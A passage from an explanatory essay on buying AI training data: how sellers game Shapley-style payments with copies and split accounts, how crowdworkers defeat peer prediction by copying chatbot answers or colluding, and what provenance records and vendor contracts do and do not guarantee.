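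Another solution is the Banzhaf value, which averages a seller's contribution over every possible group of the other sellers. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists it among several payment rules that resist copying. In this example, Anna would still get $300 in total after making one copy, and less if she made more. But her first copy would cut Ben's payment from $300 to $150, so she could use copies to hurt a competitor.

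A seller can also gain by splitting data without copying any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe two datasets that are worthless separately but valuable together. If the pair is worth $1,000, each owner gets $500. If one owner divides her data between two accounts and the buyer needs both parts, each of the three accounts gets a third of the money, so she collects $667. Burnat and Davidson prove that a buyer who pays every account exactly its Shapley value can't prevent this.

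Their own method groups similar items and treats each group as one seller. In a test with eight sellers, a cheat who copied data across several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule, but 0.96 times with grouping. A cheat who split data among three accounts without copying it earned about 1.6 times the honest payment either way, because the accounts held no similar items to group. Looser matching raised this to 1.84 times by grouping unrelated sellers.

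A fee for each account would limit splitting, because every additional account brings in less than the one before. In the $1,000 example, the second account adds $167, the third $83 and the fourth $50. A $60 fee on each extra one would stop the owner at three accounts, and only a fee above $167 would stop her from splitting at all.

Sellers can also lie about their costs of providing the data. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that Shapley payments encourage this when the buyer uses the reported costs to decide how much to buy from each seller. The paper recommends payment rules from auction theory. In the simplest case, a buyer choosing between equivalent archives takes the cheapest and pays the second-lowest asking price, so the winner gains nothing by overstating its costs. But the analysis assumes that everyone knows how useful each seller's data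 is, and a first-time buyer of a workplace archive doesn't.

### Paying people whose answers predict each other's

When a buyer can't measure usefulness, it can compare answers from different people. In peer prediction, the buyer pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's answers to the same questions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original method, published by Miller and colleagues in 2005. Under this method, people earn the most by answering honestly if everyone else does, even though the buyer never learns the right answers. But dishonest answers can earn just as much. For example, if everyone says that every photograph contains a bicycle, each person's answers predict the others' perfectly.

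Newer versions avoid this by penalising pairs of workers for giving matching answers to different questions. Suppose half the photographs contain a bicycle and honest workers are right 90 per cent of the time. Two honest workers give matching answers 82 per cent of the time on the same photograph and 50 per cent of the time on different photographs, so they score 82 minus 50, or 32 points. Two workers who always say "bicycle" match 100 per cent of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

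Workers can cheat this method with chatbots. If two workers copy their answers from the same chatbot, their answers always match on the same photograph but only half the time on different ones, so they score 50 points, more than the honest workers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the buyer also ask a chatbot the questions, then compare workers' answers only within groups of photographs for which the chatbot gave the same answer. Workers who copied the chatbot give the same answer for every photograph in a group, so they score zero. If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, honest workers still score about 20 points, because they agree with each other on some of the photographs it got wrong.

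One test of this method used people's ratings of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with some of the raters replaced by simulated cheats. The method ranked a real rater above a cheat 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the best alternatives. On labels for offensive comments, it was only one or two points better than the best alternative.

The method works best when the buyer uses the same model as the cheaters. The strongest model in the tests was GPT-4, and today's models may imitate human ratings more closely. Workers can also collude without a chatbot. If they secretly agree to answer "bicycle" whenever a photograph's file number is odd, they score 50 points, and the buyer can't use a chatbot to detect the pattern. Assigning photographs to workers at random helps only if most workers aren't colluding. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction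 to train and evaluate language models, proves results about participants who deceive alone but leaves collusion for further research.

Buyers can compare whole datasets in a similar way. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) divides a fixed budget into equal shares and reduces each seller's share according to a score for their data's quality. With $3,000 and three sellers, each can earn up to $1,000. But if one seller enters under two names, there are four shares of $750, and that seller can earn up to $1,500. Comparison also fails if the buyer's best option is to buy from only one seller, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model of free samples.

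Researchers disagree about whether peer prediction is better than auditing some of the work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that adding peer prediction to random audits means the buyer needs more audits to make honesty worthwhile, because an honest worker loses the payments for agreement if everyone else is cheating together. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures how many audits would motivate workers as well as a given peer prediction scheme does, and suggests that the savings from peer prediction could be considerable. The 2016 paper sets a stricter test, requiring honesty to be the only stable outcome or the one that everyone prefers.

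### What provenance can prove

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who made it. A digital signature identifies who issued a file and reveals any later change, so a seller can't pass off invented articles as a newspaper's. Like the certificates in Mano and colleagues' scheme, a signature lets the buyer trace fakes to the seller who signed them, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true.

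If an independent service recorded a file's fingerprint in 2020, the file can't contain text from ChatGPT, which appeared two years later. A date the seller typed into the file doesn't prove this. Even a genuine date doesn't show that the text is accurate, and a developer that accepts only old text can't teach its model about recent events.

Licensing text directly from a known publisher removes the brokers and anonymous accounts through which fakes can enter, and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. But a genuine publisher can still sell slanted text. RT could sign and date every article correctly, and a newspaper could include articles that a gear cable company paid for. A developer that knows where text came from can decide how much of each publisher's text to use, but that information is easily lost when other websites copy the text, as they did with Chinese state media.

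### What vendors and laboratories disclose

The few public contracts give buyers much less protection than these proposals would. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022) sells training data "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, complete or free of errors. The company's liability can't exceed what the buyer paid, and ending the contract brings no refund. The buyer may not try to discover the data's source or how the company compiled it. The right to audit belongs to the seller, which can inspect the buyer's records. As in the Spirit Airlines sale, the main protection concerns rights rather than quality, with Defined.ai covering claims that the data infringes American intellectual property or data protection rights.

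ContentX (2026) also forbids buyers from investigating its source materials and methods, and says that some of its data comes from other suppliers. Its published licence still has blanks for the company's address, so it is weak evidence of what real buyers sign. Large laboratories probably negotiate better terms than those in either contract.

Innodata, a listed company that prepares training data, reports that revenue in its data business depends mainly on the quantity delivered or the resources used. The work must also meet each contract's conditions. These could include strict quality checks, but Innodata doesn't specify them in its description of its revenue.

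The publicly known vendor disputes are about other problems. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach that may have exposed how leading models are trained, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a lawsuit about the buyer's conduct rather than the quality of the seller's data. The dispute is over whether Alexi, a legal AI company, broke its licence by using data from Fastcase for generative AI.

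No large laboratory appears to have published how much purchased data it rejects, how often it audits vendors or whether it has ever recovered money for fake data. Kled's rejection figures are a rare exception, and they came from a seller.
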